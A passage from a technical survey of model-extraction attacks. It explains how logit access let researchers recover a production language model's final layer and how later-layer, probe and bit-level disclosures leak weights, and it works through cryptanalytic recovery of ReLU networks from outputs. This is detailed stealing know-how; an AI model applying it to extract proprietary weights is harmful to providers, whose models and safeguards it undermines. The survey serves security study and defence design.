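OpenAI and Google both altered their interfaces after Carlini and colleagues told them about the attack. OpenAI stopped the logit bias from affecting the log-probabilities it returned. The attack was still possible, because a user can raise a token's bias until the model picks that token, and the bias required equals the gap between that token's logit and the highest one. The best version of this method took 3.7 queries per logit instead of 0.25. Finlayson and colleagues pointed out that an attacker who already knows the d-dimensional space needs only d logits from each new output and can compute the rest. They knew of no way to recover full outputs from an interface without a logit bias,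 but removing it would take away a tool that customers use to block or favour certain words.

Adding noise to the logits hides the matrix better than it hides the width. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) tested this on a toy model of width 64. The error in the recovered matrix grew in proportion to the noise, but even noise as large as the logits didn't hide the width. Carlini and colleagues disguised the width of GPT-2 Small by adding columns to W and feeding them random numbers, which made the model appear to have 1,024 dimensions.

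By October 2025, OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that still returned log-probabilities, and only for a handful of models. *Accountability and Forensics in the Era of Closed Language Models* (Finlayson, 2026) describes GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini as text in, text out. A research interface that returned full logits would remove the protection that text-only output provides, and the attack would need far fewer queries than the original. Carlini and colleagues budgeted up to 40 million queries for the babbage matrix, but slightly more than 2,048 would have been enough if each had returned the whole logit vector.

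### Beneath the last layer

Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their attack to a second layer. Khilar examined what stands in the way, using a toy model whose final hidden state is

g = norm(x + W₂ tanh(W₁x))

The width is 64 and the tanh layer has 32 neurons. The vector x comes from earlier in the model and varies in only 8 of the 64 directions. An attacker who has recovered the last layer up to a rotation also knows every g up to that rotation.

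The rank of the outputs is 40, with 8 directions from x and 32 from the neurons. But x has only 8 degrees of freedom, so the hidden states lie on a curved 8-dimensional surface inside that 40-dimensional space. Similarly, a circle is a one-dimensional curve that takes two coordinates to draw. Khilar estimated the surface's dimension at 7 to 8 from small neighbourhoods of hidden states. The attacker can infer from the gap between 8 and 40 that there is a nonlinear layer underneath, which the rank alone would not reveal.

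But it doesn't give the attacker W₁. Since x always stays within its 8 directions, the way W₁ acts on the other 56 never affects the output, which leaves 32 × 56 = 1,792 of its 2,048 weights undetermined. The attacker can't even determine the number of neurons, because two neurons with the same incoming weights and opposite outgoing weights cancel out. Khilar concludes that the attack stops at one layer because the information is missing, so a cleverer method wouldn't help.

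This conclusion is tentative for real models. The 8 directions were chosen for the toy model, the residual stream of a large model may vary in many more, and Khilar leaves realistic architectures as an open question. Writing x, rather than just reading it, would supply the missing directions.

### Reading only between blocks

Suppose the interface returns the residual stream before and after each block and nothing in between. Subtracting one from the other leaves what the block added. For a block that contains only a feed-forward layer without biases, this is

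y − x = W₂σ(W₁x)

The user knows x and y, but the equation isn't linear in the unknowns, because W₂ multiplies a function of W₁. If the user knew W₁, they could compute σ(W₁x) and find W₂ by least squares. The rank argument from the last layer doesn't help, because feed-forward layers are usually wider than the residual stream and their output can point in any direction.

If the interface exposes only the inputs and outputs of each block, recovering the weights is still much easier than extracting the whole model at once. A model with 32 blocks can be treated as 32 separate shallow networks. Every token provides d output numbers per block, and a mistake in recovering one block doesn't affect the next, because the next block's true inputs are known.

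If σ is ReLU and the user can write x, the earlier trick of negating the input still gives some linear equations. Subtracting what the block adds to −x from what it adds to x gives W₂W₁x. Doing this for d linearly independent vectors gives the product W₂W₁, but not the two factors.

The factors show up where a neuron switches. Between such points the block is linear, and the user can measure its matrix of slopes with small steps in each direction. When neuron j switches on, the slopes change by vⱼwⱼᵀ, where wⱼ is its row of W₁ and vⱼ is its column of W₂. If w = (2, −1) and v = (3, 1), for instance, the change is

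[[6, −3], [2, −1]]

Both rows are multiples of (2, −1) and both columns are multiples of (3, 1), so one switch reveals the neuron's incoming and outgoing weights together, up to a scale factor that ReLU leaves undetermined. If the block returned a single number instead of a vector, the user would see only one row of this matrix and have to find the outgoing weights separately.

The user can't tell from the change alone whether the neuron switched on or off, so each matrix Cⱼ measured in this way equals either vⱼwⱼᵀ or its negative. The product settles this, because

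s₁C₁ + s₂C₂ + … + s_mC_m = W₂W₁

where each sⱼ is 1 or −1. These are d² linear equations in m unknown signs. In general they have one solution as long as m is at most d², and feed-forward layers are far narrower than that.

Real blocks are harder because an attention layer comes first, and the user doesn't see what it passes to the feed-forward layer. If the input is a single token, the attention layer reduces to one unknown matrix, but this matrix sits inside the nonlinear function along with W₁. Of the results described so far, the closest is Bhattamishra and colleagues' method, which recovers a one-head attention layer followed by a ReLU layer. For a full block with several heads, normalisation and a gated layer, the user would have to train a copy of the block on its inputs and outputs, with no guarantee of finding the right weights. With one more hook point, between the attention layer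 and the feed-forward layer, the user could work on each layer separately.

### A few scores instead of the whole vector

Some interfaces might return only summaries of an activation. A typical summary is a probe score, a weighted sum of a vector's entries that researchers use to detect some property, such as whether a statement is true. With k probes, the scores are Py, where P is a matrix with k rows. If the layer computes y = Wx + b and the user knows x, then

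Py = (PW)x + Pb

The scores P(Wx + b) are linear in PW and Pb, so n + 1 independent samples determine both. Each row of PW is a weighted sum of the rows of W, so the user learns only k such sums about W. Adding any matrix N with PN = 0 to W leaves every score unchanged.

The 2 by 2 layer from the earlier examples has the rows (1, −2) and (3, 0.5) and the biases 0.5 and −1. A probe that adds the two pre-activations returns −0.5 at (0, 0), 3.5 at (1, 0) and −2 at (0, 1), so the user learns that the rows add up to (4, −1.5) and the biases to −0.5. A layer with the rows (0, 0) and (4, −1.5) and the biases 0 and −0.5 would give the same probe output for every input. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, ten probes determine 40,960 of the 16.8 million numbers needed to specify the weights, or 0.24%.

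This protection depends on the provider keeping the probes fixed. If users can submit their own, 4,096 independent probes reveal the whole matrix, and a user can spread them over as many sessions as they like. The protection is stronger if the interface returns only scores for the layer's input as well, because the user then doesn't know x and the equations above have unknowns on both sides.

It also matters whether the probe is applied before or after the nonlinearity. A probe score of σ(Wx + b) is a weighted sum of neurons, like the output of a network with one hidden layer. For example, the 2-2-1 network from the first section returns 3h₁ − h₂ + 1, which is one probe score of its two hidden neurons plus a constant. Such an output can often determine every neuron up to order and scale. So a single score taken after the nonlinearity may be enough to recover all of W, but the user would need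 the harder methods for outputs-only access.

Averages offer less protection than one might expect. If the interface returns only the mean of y over all the tokens in a text, and the user knows the mean of x, the two are still related by

mean(y) = W · mean(x) + b

Each text now gives one sample instead of hundreds, but n + 1 texts that are varied enough still determine the layer. As with probes, this works only before the nonlinearity.

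If a layer has no bias, a user who sees only the length of Wx can still recover W up to a rotation or reflection of its outputs. The squared length is xᵀWᵀWx, which is linear in the n(n + 1)/2 distinct entries of WᵀW, so the user can solve for those entries. For the 2 by 2 layer with its biases removed, the inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) give squared lengths of 10, 4.25 and 13.25. The first two are the squared lengths of the columns of W. The third is 1 less than their sum, so twice the dot product of the columns is −1, and the dot product is −0.5. This is the ellipse problem in reverse, and it has the same drawback, since a layer with 1,000 inputs would require 500,500 samples.

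### Knowing only which neurons are on

The smallest disclosure considered here is one bit per neuron. The user learns only whether the neuron is on, meaning that w·x + b is positive. These inequalities narrow the weights down slowly, but a user who chooses the inputs can turn them into equations. The user starts with one input where the neuron is on and another where it is off, then repeatedly halves the distance between the two inputs to close in on a critical point, where the neuron switches and w·x + b = 0. Forty halvings shrink the distance by a factor of about a trillion.

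The first neuron of the 2-2-1 network is on at (0, 0). Moving along one axis, the user finds that it switches at (−0.5, 0), and along the other at (0, 1). This gives

−0.5w₁ + b = 0

w₂ + b = 0

so w₁ = 2b and w₂ = −b. Because the neuron is on at (0, 0), b is positive, and the weights and bias are a positive multiple of (2, −1) and 1. A neuron with n inputs takes n independent critical points. The bits leave its scale open, but ReLU networks allow any positive scale. They do settle the sign, which is one of the hardest things to determine from outputs alone. The user can then compute the first layer's activations and move on to the second.

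Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues (2024), in *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks*, obtained this kind of information by running networks on a microcontroller and recording its electromagnetic emissions. The emissions differed depending on whether a ReLU neuron was on or off, even though the code took the same time in both cases. The attacker needs physical access to the device and knowledge of the architecture, but sees only the network's predicted label and has none of its training data. The attacker uses the on-off readings to split the network into linear parts, then solves them one by one.

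This method produced copies of a fully connected network with 1.7 million parameters, nearly twice as many as in any earlier extraction of this type, and of a shortened version of the image classifier MobileNetv1. The copies gave the same label as the originals on 93.2% and 88.4% of inputs, respectively. They were also useful for planning attacks, since over 95% of the misleading inputs built with a copy also worked on the original. These figures measure agreement in predictions, not how close the individual weights were. The results also show that on-off readings help with layers on which earlier attacks of this type had failed, including pooling layers and depthwise separable convolutions.

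### Extraction with extra help

Biswas and colleagues, whose error bound came up earlier, meant to extract networks from predicted labels alone, but their program also uses information that a label-only interface wouldn't return. It finds critical points using exact gradients and the gaps between output scores, then sorts these points by neuron using hidden activations. It also reads the true weights of the earlier layers. Biswas and colleagues list all of this and call their experiments assisted extraction.

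They compared ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, with Leaky ReLU, which multiplies them by a small constant, here 0.01. For the deepest of four hidden layers, the table gives the number of neurons whose weights they recovered up to scale and sign, over eight runs with different random seeds.

| Total hidden neurons | Neurons in the deepest hidden layer | Recovered with ReLU | Recovered with Leaky ReLU |
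|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 8 | 4–5 | 2–5 |
| 56 | 8 | 0 | 0–1 |
| 256 | 64 | 0 | 51–57 |

In single runs on the largest networks, two image classifiers with 832 hidden neurons, the program recovered 58 of the 64 neurons in the deepest layer with Leaky ReLU and none with ReLU. On the smallest network, ReLU did better on average.

A likely reason is that a ReLU neuron passes on no signal when it is off. If a third-layer neuron is off at all the critical points of a fourth-layer neuron, those points give no information about the weight connecting the two. A Leaky ReLU neuron still passes on a weak signal when it is off. In the 256-neuron ReLU network, two third-layer neurons stayed off on more than 200,000 test inputs, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

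The comparison isn't entirely fair, though. For Leaky ReLU, the program accepted a candidate if it agreed closely enough with the neuron's true weights, a check that no real attacker could make. For ReLU, it used a stricter numerical test. Some of the gap in results may come from the difference in tests or from the networks' different trained weights.

The program depended heavily on its extra information. When Biswas and colleagues withheld the score gaps that help it find critical points, the number of neurons it recovered in the 256-neuron networks fell from 142 to 24 with ReLU and from 231 to 88 with Leaky ReLU. In another test, they used reconstructed weights instead of the true ones in the step that determines each neuron's sign. The share of correct signs dropped from 69% to 46%, no better than guessing, but the copies still agreed with the originals on 99.7% of inputs on average.

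Using hidden activations to solve linear equations would have been far more useful than using them to sort critical points. Leaky ReLU is invertible, so a user who can read the activations on both sides of the deepest layer in the 256-neuron network needs 65 independent samples to recover all of the layer's 64 neurons, with the correct signs, scales and biases. With ReLU, neurons that rarely or never fire would still cause the problems described earlier.

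## How can a ReLU network be extracted from its outputs alone?

An attacker who sees only the outputs never sees a hidden vector, so they can't write linear equations for a hidden layer in the usual way. They can instead use the kinks that ReLU neurons create in the outputs. Each active neuron passes on its pre-activation unchanged and each inactive neuron passes on zero, so the network acts as a single linear function as long as no neuron switches between off and on. Its slope changes only at critical points, where some neuron switches. Each critical point appears in the outputs as a kink whose shape depends on the weights of the neuron that switched.

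Carlini and colleagues built their 2020 attack on these kinks. It has five steps.

1. Search along lines through the input space for critical points.
2. Measure how much the slope changes at each critical point in different directions. This gives the ratios between the weights of the neuron that switched.
3. Group the critical points that belong to the same neuron and combine their results.
4. Find each neuron's sign.
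5. Treat the layer as known, which researchers call peeling it off, and repeat the process on the next layer.

The third step produces each neuron's signature, which *Normal Alignment* (2026) defines as the neuron's weights divided by the first of them. For example, the weights (2, −1) have the signature (1, −0.5). As the first section explained, a positive scale factor can stay unknown. But if the first weight is negative, dividing by it flips the signs of all the weights, and the recovered neuron is active where the real one is inactive. The fourth step therefore has to recover the sign of each neuron, a single bit, and this turned out to be the hardest part of the attack.

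### A network with two hidden neurons

The 2-2-1 network from the first section shows how the steps work. Its output is

f(x) = 3·ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ + 1) − ReLU(x₁ + 3x₂ − 2) + 1

The attacker knows there are two hidden neurons but doesn't know any of the weights or biases. They first query points on the line (t, 0). Around t = −3 the output is always 1, and around t = 0 it is 6t + 4. If there is only one kink between these points, it must be where the two lines meet, at t = −0.5. Both lines equal 1 there, and a query confirms that the output is 1. Around t = 4 the output is 5t + 6, which meets 6t + 4 at t = 2. Both lines equal 16 there, which a query also confirms. The critical points are therefore (−0.5, 0) and (2, 0).

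Jagielski and colleagues introduced the shortcut of intersecting the two lines, which gives more than 20 binary digits of accuracy with a handful of queries. Repeatedly halving the interval adds only one binary digit per step.

The confirming query can produce a false positive. Suppose the attacker had compared only the two ends of the line, t = −3 and t = 4. The lines 1 and 5t + 6 meet at t = −1, where the predicted output is 1. The true output there is also 1, so the attacker would record a critical point that doesn't exist and miss both real ones. Carlini and colleagues found such cases rare in practice. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) added a check that the slope differs on the two sides of the candidate. At t = −1 the slope is zero on both sides, so this check rejects the false point.

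Next come the weights. From a critical point x*, the attacker takes a small step of length ε in a direction e, and another in the opposite direction. If the neuron that switches has weights w and outgoing weight v, then

f(x* + εe) + f(x* − εe) − 2f(x*) = ε·v·|w·e|

This is called a second difference. One of the two steps turns the neuron on, which contributes vε|w·e|. The rest of the network is linear near x*, so its contributions cancel. The table gives the results for ε = 0.1.

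| Critical point | Along x₁ | Along x₂ | Along both at once | Signature | Bias on the same scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.5, 0) | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | (1, −0.5) | 0.5 |
| (2, 0) | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.4 | (1, 3) | −2 |

In the first row, 0.6 is twice 0.3, so the first weight is twice the second in magnitude. The absolute value in the formula hides whether the two weights have the same sign, so the attacker also steps along both inputs at once. The effects would add up to 0.9 if the signs matched, but the result is 0.3, the difference between them, so the signs are opposite. In the second row the effects add up, so the signs match. The attacker can then solve for the bias, because the pre-activation is zero at a critical point.

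At (2, 0) the first neuron is on and accounts for most of the output, but it contributes nothing to the second differences. If the network had several outputs, each would have its own v. *Beyond Scalar Probes* (Abad, Carlet and colleagues, 2026) uses all the outputs together, which also reveals information about the outgoing weights.

To find the first neuron's sign, the attacker moves in a direction that doesn't affect the second neuron, such as (3, −1), since 1·3 + 3·(−1) = 0. Starting from (−0.5, 0), a step of (0.3, −0.1) raises the output from 1 to 3.1, while the opposite step leaves it at 1. The neuron therefore turns on in the direction (3, −1). The recovered formula x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 0.5 also rises in that direction, so its sign is correct. If the attacker had divided by the second weight instead of the first, the formula would have been −2x₁ + x₂ − 1, which falls in that direction, so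 its sign would have needed flipping.

The direction (1, 2) can test the second neuron's sign because it leaves the first neuron's pre-activation unchanged. From (2, 0), a step of (0.1, 0.2) lowers the output from 16 to 15.3, and the opposite step leaves it at 16, so this sign is also correct.

Only the output layer is left:

f(x) = c₁·ReLU(x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 0.5) + c₂·ReLU(x₁ + 3x₂ − 2) + d

The outputs at (−0.5, 0), (2, 0) and (4, 0) are 1, 16 and 26, which give three linear equations:

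d = 1

2.5c₁ + d = 16

4.5c₁ + 2c₂ + d = 26

The solution is c₁ = 6, c₂ = −1 and d = 1. The copy's first neuron has incoming weights half as large as the original's and an outgoing weight twice as large, so the two networks compute the same function.

### Earlier attacks

In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) studied a simpler problem in which the attacker can also ask for gradients, the slopes of the output with respect to each input. A service might return gradients to explain its decisions, since they show which inputs mattered most. The change in the gradient at a neuron's critical point reveals all of that neuron's weights, up to scale and sign, so the attacker doesn't have to measure one direction at a time. For networks with one layer of h hidden neurons, no biases and linearly independent weight vectors, they proved that a number of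 queries proportional to h log h is enough, however many inputs the network has. With outputs alone, their method takes about d times as many queries, where d is the number of inputs.

A copy can also be trained to match a model's gradients. In one experiment with a convolutional network that recognises handwritten digits, a copy reached 95% accuracy with 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 queries without gradients. Averaging each gradient over nearby inputs, as some explanation tools do, made practically no difference.

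Jagielski and colleagues then turned the theory into a working attack on networks with one hidden layer, using only their outputs. On a digit classifier with 100,000 parameters, their copy chose the same label as the original for 99.98% of test images. The remaining disagreements arose because about one slope measurement in 10,000 went wrong. A single wrong weight wouldn't matter much by itself, but the attacker uses the weights to compute the neuron's bias, and a wrong bias affects every input.

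*Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* extended the theory to networks of any depth and to attackers who don't know the architecture. Its experiments recovered the first layer of networks with up to four layers, but recovered the second layer only in two-layer networks.

### Why deeper layers are harder

Suppose the small network had a second hidden layer, with a neuron that computes ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 3). This neuron switches where h₁ + h₂ = 3, which is the line 3x₁ + 2x₂ = 4 where both first-layer neurons are on and the line 2x₁ − x₂ = 2 where only the first is on. Its critical points therefore form a line that bends where the second neuron in the first layer switches. A first-layer neuron's critical points form a straight line, or a flat surface when there are more than two inputs. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* proved that, in almost all networks that meet a mild condition, a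 neuron's boundary bends exactly where it crosses the boundary of a neuron in an earlier layer.

A search along a line finds critical points from every layer. To pick out those from the first layer, Carlini and colleagues run the first-layer procedure on all of them. A first-layer neuron gives the same weight ratios at all its critical points, so the attacker keeps only the results that repeat. The second-layer neuron in the example would give weights in the ratio 3 to 2 at the point (1, 0.5), but 2 to −1 at (1, 0). The method requires at least two critical points for each neuron. If a random search is equally likely to hit any of N neurons, the attacker needs well over N log N points.

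*A Protection against the Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chabanne, Despiegel and Guiga, 2020) proposes a defence that makes this sorting harder. It inserts small extra networks that pass their inputs on almost unchanged, with some added noise. The extra neurons add boundaries that the attacker would have to tell apart from the real ones.

#### Limited control over the hidden vector

The attacker could change x₁ while keeping x₂ fixed in the first layer, but there may be no input that changes h₁ while keeping h₂ fixed in the second. Carlini and colleagues therefore take small steps in random directions and use the layers they have already recovered to compute the resulting hidden vectors. Combined with the measured second differences, these vectors give linear equations for the neuron's weights. The equations resemble those for read access, except that the attacker calculates the hidden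 vectors instead of reading them.

Canales-Martínez and colleagues measured how much control an attacker keeps in a trained network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons. They counted the independent directions in which small changes to the input could move the hidden vector. The count averaged 127 after the first layer, 80 after the second, 71 after the third, and 68 from the fourth layer on. A ReLU layer blocks whatever passes through its inactive neurons, but the number of directions doesn't halve at every layer because each weight matrix mixes the remaining directions before the next ReLU, so most of them get through.

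#### Weights hidden behind inactive neurons

At the point (1, 0), the second first-layer neuron is off, so measurements there can't reveal the weight of its connection to the second-layer neuron. At (1, 0.5) both first-layer neurons are on. If the two connections have weights a₁ and a₂, the second-layer neuron's slopes there are

a₁(2, −1) + a₂(1, 3)

The measured ratio of 3 to 2 is possible only if a₁ = a₂, which is correct, since both weights are 1.

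In a wide layer, about half the neurons are off at any given point, and they may never all be on at once, so the attacker has to assemble a neuron's weights from several partial results. For example, suppose one critical point gives (1, ?, 2, −3) and another gives (?, 5, 4, −6). In the two positions they share, the second result is twice the first, so the combined weights are (2, 5, 4, −6), up to scale. If no single factor had matched both positions, the points would have belonged to different neurons. Combining the results therefore also sorts the critical points by neuron.

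Because measurements are never exact, Carlini and colleagues' program links two results if enough of their entries agree to within 10⁻⁵, and treats each group of linked results as one neuron. The TraintoDefend defence interferes with this step by changing how similar the neurons' weights are to one another. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) describes a clustering method meant to overcome this defence.

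The attacker must also find more critical points of the same neuron. Carlini and colleagues start from one and move along the neuron's boundary until it bends, where an earlier neuron switches on or off. Past the bend, a different set of earlier neurons is on, so a new measurement there can supply missing weights. To find where the boundary continues, they search the edges of a small square around the bend. The edges cross the two neurons' boundaries at four points, and they can discard the two that lie on the earlier neuron's boundary. They then enlarge the square until it meets a third boundary, because points further from the bend give a more accurate direction.

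#### Errors that carry forward

Taking second differences means subtracting outputs that are almost equal, which loses much of their precision. Carlini and colleagues recovered first-layer weights with an error of about 10⁻⁶. They used these weights to compute the inputs to the second layer, where the error grew to about 10⁻⁴. An error of that size can make the third layer impossible to recover.

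To reduce error, the extraction method refines each layer's recovered weights before moving on to the next layer. It uses those weights to calculate inputs at which a neuron should be at a critical point, then searches nearby for the true critical points. The neuron's pre-activation is exactly zero at these points, so each one gives a much more accurate linear equation. The search sometimes finds another neuron's critical point by mistake, so the equations are solved with a fit that tolerates outliers. Refinement reduced the relative error from about 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻¹¹ or less.

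### What the 2020 attack recovered

The attack assumes a known architecture, free choice of inputs, full 64-bit outputs and, only for simplicity, a single output number. Carlini and colleagues consider only one assumption essential, that the network uses ReLU or another function made of straight pieces. The attack depends on finding kinks, which a smooth function such as tanh doesn't have.

The table shows their results. The output error is an upper limit over a bounded range of inputs, and the weight error accounts for differences in the order and scale of the neurons.

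| Network | Weights | Queries | Queries per weight | Largest output error | Largest weight error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784-32-1 | 25,120 | 2^19.2 (602,000) | 24 | 6 × 10⁻⁹ | 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 784-128-1 | 100,480 | 2^21.5 (3.0 million) | 30 | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 10-10-10-1 | 210 | 2^16.0 (66,000) | 312 | 4 × 10⁻¹² | 1 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 10-20-20-1 | 620 | 2^17.1 (140,000) | 227 | 2 × 10⁻¹² | 7 × 10⁻¹² |
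| 40-20-10-10-1 | 1,110 | 2^17.8 (228,000) | 206 | 9 × 10⁻⁸ | 7 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 80-40-20-1 | 4,020 | 2^18.5 (371,000) | 92 | 7 × 10⁻¹³ | 1 × 10⁻¹² |

(Carlini and colleagues list 420 parameters for the 10-20-20-1 network, but its three matrices have 200, 400 and 20 entries.)

The 784-128-1 network, a digit classifier, took less than an hour to extract. Jagielski and colleagues' attack used less than half as many queries on a network of this shape, but the copy's output could be wrong by as much as 34. On the 10-10-10-1 network, the method from *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* took 64 times as many queries, and it failed in all ten attempts on the 10-20-20-1 network.

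These results are for particular networks, and some others are far harder to extract. Jagielski and colleagues constructed networks with 3k neurons that return zero on all but 1 in pᵏ inputs, where p is the number of values each input can take. With 30 neurons (k = 10) and pixels that have 256 possible values, finding the inputs that give nonzero outputs can take on the order of 256¹⁰ queries, or about 10²⁴.

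The deepest network in the table has three hidden layers, and no hidden layer after the first has more than 40 inputs or 20 neurons. The main obstacle to attacking larger networks was the computing time needed to find the signs, rather than the number of queries, which grows only polynomially with network size.

### Why finding the signs took exponential time

In the worked example, the attacker found each sign by moving one neuron while holding the other still. This is usually possible in the first hidden layer if it has no more neurons than inputs. It gets harder in deeper layers, because the attacker loses control over the hidden vector. Canales-Martínez and colleagues estimate that for this to work, each layer would have to be about half as wide as the one before it. Most networks of practical interest don't narrow like this, and many have layers wider than their inputs.

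For such networks, Carlini and colleagues try every combination of signs. To test a combination, they collect critical points of one neuron in the next layer. At each point, the neuron's pre-activation v·h + b is zero, where h is the hidden vector entering the neuron, v is its weight vector and b is its bias. If the signs are right, some nonzero v and some b satisfy this equation at every point. If any sign is wrong, the computed hidden vectors are wrong, so almost certainly no such solution exists.

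One example is the second-layer neuron ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 3), although its network is small enough for the easier method. The table shows the hidden vectors the attacker would compute at four of the neuron's critical points.

| Critical point | Both signs right | First sign wrong | Second sign wrong | Both signs wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (3, 0) | (0, 0) | (3, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 0.5) | (2.5, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) | (2.5, 0) | (0, 0) |
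| (0.5, 1.25) | (0.75, 2.25) | (0, 2.25) | (0.75, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (−1, 2) | (0, 3) | (3, 3) | (0, 0) | (3, 0) |

When both signs are right, the two entries always add up to 3, so v = (1, 1) and b = −3 solve all four equations. Each of the other columns contains the vector (0, 0), which forces b to be zero, and the remaining vectors then force both entries of v to be zero. The test works only if each first-layer neuron is on at some of the points and off at others, which is another reason to follow a boundary past its bends.

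The same critical points can test every combination, so trying more takes no extra queries. But a layer with d neurons has 2ᵈ combinations. The widest layer in Carlini and colleagues' results with more neurons than inputs has 20 neurons, which gives about a million combinations. A layer with 256 neurons has about 10⁷⁷, far too many for any computer to try.

### Finding the signs in polynomial time

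Canales-Martínez and colleagues replaced this search with three methods, each suited to different layers. The computing time for each method grows polynomially with the size of the network.

The first method finds all the signs in a layer by solving one system of linear equations. In the 2-2-1 network, the slopes of the output at (0, 0) are 6 along x₁ and −3 along x₂. These slopes must be a combination of the two signatures:

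c₁(1, −0.5) + c₂(1, 3) = (6, −3)

The solution is c₁ = 6 and c₂ = 0, so the second neuron is off at (0, 0). The recovered formula x₁ + 3x₂ − 2 is negative there, so its sign is correct. If the attacker had recovered −x₁ − 3x₂ + 2, it would have been positive where the neuron is off, and they would have known to flip it. The first neuron is on, and its formula gives 0.5, so that sign is correct too.

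This method needs only d + 1 queries for a layer with d neurons. However, the attacker must move the hidden vector in enough independent directions to get d independent equations. In practice, this usually limits the method to the first two hidden layers, and it works there only if the network does not widen.

#### The neuron wiggle

The second method, the neuron wiggle, works with partial control of the layer's input. At a critical point of the target neuron, the attacker makes a small change to the network's input that moves the neuron's pre-activation as much as possible. The best change to the layer's input is parallel to the neuron's weights, or as close to parallel as the attacker's control allows. The attacker can find this change without knowing the overall sign of the weights, because a wrong sign would only reverse the change's direction.

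The attacker then makes the change in both directions. Let s be the target neuron's effect on the output when it is on, and let r be the combined effect of the layer's other neurons. The output changes by s + r in the direction that turns the target neuron on, and by −r in the opposite direction. The attacker guesses that the neuron is on in the direction with the larger change.

If s = 3 and r = 1, the changes are 4 and −1, and the guess is right. If s = 3 and r = −2, the changes are 1 and 2, and the guess is wrong. The guess is wrong only when s and r have opposite signs and |s| < 2|r|. Since the effects of later layers vary from one critical point to another, the attacker can repeat the test at many points and take a majority vote. Canales-Martínez and colleagues used 200 points for each neuron.

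The votes become less reliable as the attacker loses control over the hidden vector, but only gradually. By their rough estimate, if the attacker can move the hidden vector in d of its n directions, s shrinks to √(d/n) of its full size while r stays about the same. With 68 directions out of 256, s is about half its full size.

Voting is less reliable in the last hidden layer. No ReLU follows it, so each neuron's outgoing weights have the same effect at every critical point. If these weights are small, the vote may give the wrong sign however many points the attacker tests. The third method relies on this constant effect. The attacker can recover the outgoing weights from second differences without knowing the signs, because a ReLU has the same kink whichever side is active. The attacker can then calculate what each neuron would contribute to an output with either sign. Each further query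 gives a linear equation in the unknown signs and the output bias, and d + 1 random inputs are normally enough to solve for them all.

#### A test on eight hidden layers

Canales-Martínez and colleagues tried the methods on an image classifier with 3,072 inputs, eight hidden layers of 256 neurons, ten outputs, and a total of 1,249,802 weights and biases. Solving one system of equations found every sign in each of the first two hidden layers in about 16 seconds per layer. The method for the last hidden layer found every sign there in about three minutes.

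The neuron wiggle recovered the signs in the five layers in between, taking about four minutes per neuron. The neurons in a layer can be processed in parallel, so a computer with 256 cores would take about four minutes per layer and roughly half an hour for the whole network. A single core would take more than three days for those five layers. The first vote was wrong for three of the 1,280 signs in these layers, all in the seventh layer. Those three votes were close, one of them 105 to 95, so the attacker would know which neurons to retest at more points.

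This experiment covered only the signs. The researchers assumed that the attacker already had the correct signature of every neuron, so they did not extract all 1.2 million parameters from the network's outputs. The attack in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* recovered both signatures and signs from predicted labels alone, but on much smaller networks.

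## How far does extraction from outputs alone reach?

Foerster, Mullins and colleagues (*Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction*, 2024) combined signature recovery with the faster sign recovery of Canales-Martínez and colleagues in one program, and found that recovering signatures now takes nearly all the time. In a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, recovering the second layer took 4.9 million queries on average. Recovering that layer's signatures took 77 minutes, while recovering its signs took seven seconds. Extracting the whole of another classifier, with two hidden layers and 16,721 parameters, took 98 minutes.

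These times vary widely between networks of the same shape. Recovering the same signatures took eight minutes instead of 77 for a second 64-neuron classifier that differed only in its random training seed. A network trained on random data took about two minutes. Carlini and colleagues tested their 2020 attack on such networks, so their results probably understate how hard it is to extract a real classifier, where many neurons rarely fire.

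### Past the third layer

Depth was a bigger problem. On a classifier with eight hidden layers of 16 neurons, Foerster and colleagues ran their program for 36 hours per layer. It recovered 6 of the 16 neurons in the fourth layer and none in the eighth.

*Navigating the Deep* traces such failures to two flaws in the original method. The first is that the program accepted a wrong solution when it had too few independent equations to determine a neuron's weights. This often happens in deep layers because the attacker has limited control over the hidden vector there.

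The second flaw is that an attacker can mistake neurons from deeper layers for neurons in the layer under attack. The second-layer neuron from the earlier example, ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 3), gives weights in the ratio 3 to 2 at both of the critical points (1, 0.5) and (0.8, 0.8), because both first-layer neurons are on at each point. An attacker who keeps every result that repeats would add a nonexistent first-layer neuron with weights (3, 2).

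The paper addresses the first flaw by raising the rank of the equations. To address the second, the attacker can discard groups of matching points that are small and leave many weights unknown. Deeper neurons tend to produce such groups because they give matching results only at points where the neurons in between are in the same on-off state. Wide networks need less of this filtering. In the fourth layer of a network with sixteen hidden layers of 256 neurons, 100,000 critical points produced 189 groups of three or more points. Only three groups were false, and none of those had more than four points. But comparing so many points with one another becomes slow.

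Signs also turned out to be harder to recover than Canales-Martínez and colleagues had suggested. They expected that testing more critical points would correct a wrong vote, but Foerster and colleagues found that the votes stop improving after about 15 points. If a neuron's weights are close to those of other neurons in its layer, any input change that affects it also affects them, and the vote can settle on the wrong sign. One wrong sign spoils the signatures in the next layer. Foerster and colleagues therefore try every combination of signs for the doubtful neurons, of which they found at most ten per layer, so this can take up to 1,024 attempts.

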